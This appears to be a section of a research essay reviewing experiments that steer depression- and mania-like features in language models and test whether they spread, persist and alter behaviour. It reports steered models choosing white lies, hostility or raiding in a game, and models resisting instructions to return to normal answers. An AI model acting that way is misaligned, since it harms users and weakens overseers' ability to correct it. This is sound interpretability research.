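Researchers also need to choose the right parts to test, and correlations are a poor guide. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that how a feature varies with a model's behaviour across ordinary prompts does not, in general, determine what changing the feature does. Ordinary prompts may never move the activations in the direction of the change, in which case they carry no information about its effect. In one example, a model was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that ranked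 first on a statistical measure of importance hardly affected the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, predictions based on correlations got the direction of change right for only 17–35% of the single features that had any effect, which is worse than guessing. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes inside it, were right for 91–97%. Psychologists have no equivalent of a gradient to help them decide which ability to train.

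Effects on other parts may still be hard to see. In the mutualism model, raising one process by a standard deviation raised each of the others by only a sixth of a standard deviation. Switching off a part can also be misleading if other parts do the same job. In Singh and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the strongest induction head could solve 98% of the problems with all the other heads in its layer switched off. Switching off only that head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, because the weaker heads made up for its loss.

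## An experiment on symptom-like features in language models

The network theory of mental disorders predicts that symptoms can keep one another active after their trigger has gone. Lee and colleagues tested this prediction in language models, where they could steer one feature for a while and then stop. Borsboom, who set out the theory in 2017, is a co-author. The first version of the paper, posted in April 2025, covered one model, and the latest version covers twelve from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families.

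They chose the network theory because it can describe a disorder without assuming a body or conscious experience, and they make no claim that language models suffer. They translate its terms as follows:

| In the network theory | In a language model |
|---|---|
| a symptom | a feature that responds to text expressing that symptom, which they call a unit |
| how strong the symptom is | the feature's activation |
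| a step in time | one round of answers |
| one symptom causing another | one unit's activation in one round changing another's in the next |
| an outside event | steering, or an instruction in the prompt |
| a disorder | joint activity that outlasts its trigger |

To count as disorder-like, the activity must also cause problematic behaviour and resist attempts to suppress it.

### Choosing the units

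Lee and colleagues began with clinical symptoms of depression and mania. They dropped those that make no sense for software, such as disturbed sleep, and those that concern movement or attention. They also dropped apathy, because a lack of emotion is normal in an AI system. They kept only symptoms that form opposite pairs:

| Dimension | Depression | Mania |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | depressed mood | manic mood |
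| View of self | low self-esteem | grandiosity |
| Bias | negativity | positivity |
| Morality | guilt | lack of remorse |
| Risk | avoiding risk | seeking risk |
| Aggression | self-harm | hostility |

The researchers could not make an ordinary sparse autoencoder learn a feature for a particular symptom, such as guilt, so they trained a supervised version on sentences that other language models had written and labelled. It had to reconstruct the activations and also make each of its first twelve features match the label for one symptom. Sentences that only analysed or denied a symptom did not count as examples of it, so the features should respond to expressions of a symptom, not just to the topic.

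The features detected the symptoms well, scoring from 0.83 to 0.99 at the earliest of four layers and above 0.91 at the other three, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Steering the model with a feature also made its answers express the matching symptom, and stronger steering made the symptom more intense.

This shows that the model's activations contain information about the twelve symptoms, but the researchers chose the list. Lee and colleagues reply that their argument does not require the symptoms to be the natural units in which a model processes information, since a symptom in the original theory may also consist of several processes. That is a reasonable defence of the translation, but the experiment can then show how twelve chosen descriptions of a model's answers influence one another, not that the model computes with twelve such variables.

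### Thirty questions, fifty rounds

In each round, the model answered the same 30 questions, five for each dimension. Some were direct, such as "Are you generally sad and depressed?", and others asked about related matters, such as energy or motivation. When answering a question, the model saw the other 29 questions with its answers from the previous round, in random order. It did not see its previous answer to that question or anything from earlier rounds.

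During rounds 1 to 25, the researchers steered one unit, but only while the model answered four of the 30 questions. For depressed mood, these were the questions on depressed mood, affect, energy and motivation. They did no steering in rounds 26 to 50. They ran ten trials for each of the twelve units.

A unit's score for a round is the sum of six terms, one per dimension, each being the unit's highest activation among the five answers on that dimension. The four steered questions always belong to a single dimension, so steering can directly affect only one term. Any rise in the other five must have come through the text of earlier answers.

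Some design choices made the activity more likely to spread. For each model and unit, the researchers picked the steering strength that produced the most activation without garbling the text. Before round 1, they also ran three short rounds with only the four steered questions to help the activity spread. The prompt told the model that it was an AI agent "capable of subjective experience" and asked it to describe that experience. A model that answered as if the questions were about software would have written less about guilt.

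### Spread and persistence

The detailed results are for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. When the researchers steered one unit, others became active over the following rounds, and many stayed active after the steering stopped. Depression units mostly activated other depression units, and mania units activated other mania units. From one round to the next, correlations were positive within each group and mostly negative between the groups.

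The persistence is the most interesting result. In an ordinary conversation, the steered answers would remain visible to the model and could keep influencing it. Here they disappeared after one round, so any effect left in round 50 had lasted through about 25 rewritings. In the first version of the study, the units generally stayed inactive when nobody had steered the model. Once steering had stopped, the same questions could therefore produce answers with few or no symptoms or answers full of them, depending on what had happened before, as hysteresis requires.

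The split into two groups is less informative because Lee and colleagues had selected symptoms with opposite meanings, and a sentence that expresses guilt can hardly also express a lack of remorse. They treat the split as a check on their method, since clinicians would expect it. The correlations also rest on less evidence than 5,880 independent samples would provide, because the sample counts every pair of successive rounds from only 120 runs, and successive rounds in a run resemble each other.

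### Inferring the links

To work out which units affected which, the researchers used the causal-discovery algorithm J-PCMCI+. It starts with a possible link from each unit in one round to each unit in the next, and drops a link if the earlier unit no longer helps to predict the later one once other units are held fixed. The researchers repeated the procedure on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and kept the links that appeared in at least 70% of them. They then fitted a small neural network to predict each unit from its apparent causes, and measured a link's strength by changing one cause slightly and recording how much the prediction changed.

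The resulting network had many loops. Links within each group were dense and positive, while links between the groups were sparser and mostly weak or negative. In the first version, which used 14 units, equations fitted to the inferred network explained on average 55% of the variance in held-out activations. Runs simulated from those equations correlated at 0.59 with the real ones.

The method assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several units. Lee and colleagues call this "strong and often difficult to justify", but adopt it because it makes the analysis manageable. The assumption rules out a common cause from the start, so the finding that units are linked cannot be evidence against one.

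The other assumption is that steering a unit directly affects only that unit. Suppose steering towards guilt makes the four steered answers sadder as well as guiltier in every round. Guilt in one round will then predict sadness in the next because the steering is still on. The algorithm may not attribute the sadness to steering, and could draw a link from guilt to sadness instead. The symptom-treatment trials have the same problem, since a therapy for insomnia may also act directly on mood. This problem is probably less serious here, because the researchers steered so few of the answers.

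The links also became stronger and denser, and activity persisted better, as models grew from 270 million parameters (Gemma 3) to 70 billion (Llama 3.3). Lee and colleagues suggest that the structure emerges with size. But larger models are also generally better at keeping their answers consistent with a long prompt, which would strengthen every correlation in this task.

### Decisions and resistance

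The researchers next tested whether the units cause problematic behaviour. In one simulation, a model asked a steered model for help with a personal problem, and the steered model chose whether to help, apologise, criticise, avoid the matter or tell a white lie. In the other, two models played five rounds of a game in which they could invest or raid to collect coconuts. If both invested, each gained one coconut, and if both raided, each lost two. If only one raided, it gained one and its partner lost two.

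Each comparison used about 300 runs with steering and 300 without. Steering generally changed related decisions in consistent and predictable ways. This shows that the units affect what a model does as well as how it describes itself. However, the steering stayed on throughout, so the simulations tested the effect of steering one unit, not whether a model behaves badly when several units keep one another active without steering.

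The resistance experiment did use joint activity. It compared sets of answers from rounds 25 and 50, in which several units were active, with sets in which steering had activated one unit in all 30 answers. Total activation was similar in the two groups. The researchers gave a model each set along with an instruction to respond normally, phrased as a plain order, a promise of reward or punishment, or a request to act like a neutral AI agent. Activations fell less when several units had been active together, and resistance was greater in larger models.

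Matching the total activation was a good precaution, but the two sets of answers were also produced differently. Steering produced every answer in the single-unit set. In the other set, it produced only four answers from round 25 and none from round 50. Steered text may be slightly odd and easier for a model to abandon.

All twelve models also received the same sets of answers, which three of the larger models had written. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but most of the models were resisting correction after reading earlier rounds that another model had answered. The resistance must therefore come from how a model continues the text it is given.

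### What the loop contributes

A language model keeps no memory between rounds except the text in its prompt. In this experiment, the researchers fed the previous answers back into the prompt. Without this step, there would have been no loop and nothing could have persisted. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar dependence in a simulated agent's emotional state. The state showed hysteresis and recovered after a disturbance when the system carried it over from turn to turn, but not when the system computed it afresh at every turn.

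The loop alone does not guarantee persistence, though. The activity would have faded if the model had drifted back a little towards neutral answers in each round. Chatbots and agents also normally have text fed back to them, so the design is artificial mainly in its questions. Lee and colleagues called the set-up a prototype in the first version, very different from the environments in which AI systems operate, and said that their causal structure describes behaviour under that design.

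It is harder to tell what the loop passes from one answer to another. Withholding a question's previous answer prevents simple copying, but the prompt still includes the model's four other answers on the same dimension. When the model is asked whether it is sad, the prompt can include what it wrote about its mood and energy a round earlier. Wording can also spread between answers. In an example from the first version, with steering towards anger, the complaint "They treat me like a second-class language model!" recurs in answers about goals, interests, emotions and difficulties. Some of that repetition may be a direct effect of the steering.

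Suppose that only the overall gloom of the answers passes from round to round, and that each round multiplies it by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 7% of the gloom remains 25 rounds after the steering stops. If it is 1, the gloom doesn't fade, and if it is above 1, the gloom grows until the answers can get no gloomier. The units would then spread and persist together even though no symptom had a particular effect on any other.

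### Pattern matching and coherent text

Lee and colleagues discuss three other explanations for their results: pattern matching, a persona, and a pull towards coherent text. They argue that each one either complements their own explanation or fits the data less well.

The first of these answers is the natural one for pattern matching. Language models learn from human writing that guilt, sadness and hopelessness go together. In the first version of the paper, the researchers proposed that steering makes a model follow such learned relations, which then spread the activity. On this view, the model acquired the network through pattern matching.

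Language models have certainly learned these patterns. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models 272 people's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers to six others. The predictions reproduced the correlations found in people but exaggerated them, even after correction for measurement error. If a model exaggerates a little each time it infers one answer from others, repeating the step could push the answers towards an extreme, as happened in the calculation when the fraction was above 1.

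But pattern matching could produce the whole result without any process like the one in a depressed person. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, illustrate this with an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in an anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after a description of a traumatic event and fell after a relaxation exercise. A model that had only learned how people answer such questionnaires would show the same changes. Learning from text can't explain why a rat stops trying to escape shocks, because the rat has never read a description of helplessness. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out extrapolation from training text. Three had tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, but their results were inconclusive.

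They also distinguish states that exist only in a model's context from states in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Starting a new conversation removes only the context states. The persistent activity in the question experiment was a context state, since the weights never changed. It continued after the steering stopped but would have ended with the conversation. The experiment does not yet seem to have been independently replicated. A replication would help show how much the result depends on the questions and the prompt.

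A tendency to produce coherent text would explain why gloomy answers lead to more gloomy answers, but it explains the resistance experiment less well. Thirty answers that all express one symptom are at least as consistent as answers that express several, yet the models stopped answering that way more readily. Unless the oddness of steered text explains this, the combination of symptoms must matter, perhaps because the symptoms support one another or because together they suggest a recognisable character.

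### A persona as a common cause

The persona explanation is the closest to a common-cause theory. A model given 29 gloomy answers may infer that the speaker is a depressed character and answer the next question as that character would. This is plausible because, in earlier work, steering a single "toxic persona" feature changed answers on many subjects.

A simple version has two steps. The persona's strength in round $t$, written $m_t$, depends on how active the units were in the previous round, and it then sets how active they are in this one:

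$$m_t=\sum_j b_j\,a_{j,t-1}, \qquad a_{i,t}=c_i\,m_t+e_{i,t}$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of unit $i$, $b_j$ is how strongly unit $j$ suggests the persona, $c_i$ is how strongly the persona expresses unit $i$, and $e_{i,t}$ is everything else. Raising unit $j$ by 1 in one round raises unit $i$ by $c_i b_j$ in the next. A causal-discovery algorithm run without data on the persona would return a dense network full of loops.

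A single scale from gloomy to elated would even produce the two groups. If $b$ and $c$ are positive for the depression units and negative for the mania units, the product $c_i b_j$ is positive within each group and negative between them. The links between groups should then be as strong as those within them, but the reported links between groups were sparser and weaker. However, an activation cannot fall below zero, so a unit that is already inactive cannot show a negative effect.

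Steering one unit and watching the others cannot rule out the persona model, because the steered answers change the persona too. The pattern of effects could rule it out. Twelve units allow 144 links from one round to the next, counting each unit's effect on itself, but the persona model sets all of them with 24 numbers. For example, if guilt raises hopelessness-related answers twice as much as it raises risk avoidance, low self-esteem must affect the two in the same ratio. Spearman checked for the same kind of regularity in school marks. Lee and colleagues do not report fitting any common-cause model, so they have not shown that a network of separate links predicts the activations better.

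A fine-tuning experiment gives some indirect support to a shared cause of symptom-like features. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) used 1,000 everyday scenarios, each with four possible reactions. They trained two models to output only the number of a depressive reaction, such as turning down a party invitation. Afterwards, the models also completed unrelated sentences more negatively and gave more depressed answers on clinical questionnaires. Training on paranoid choices produced a partly different profile, so a single tendency towards negative text would not explain all the results.

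These changes were in the weights, so they would persist in a new conversation, unlike the activity in the question experiment. But the depressive reactions covered six symptoms, including low mood, fatigue and worthlessness, so the training may have changed each one separately. Training a model on indecision alone, then testing it for guilt and hopelessness, would show whether one symptom can bring on the others. Even then, researchers would need to compare the sizes of the effects to tell whether a network or a persona produced them.
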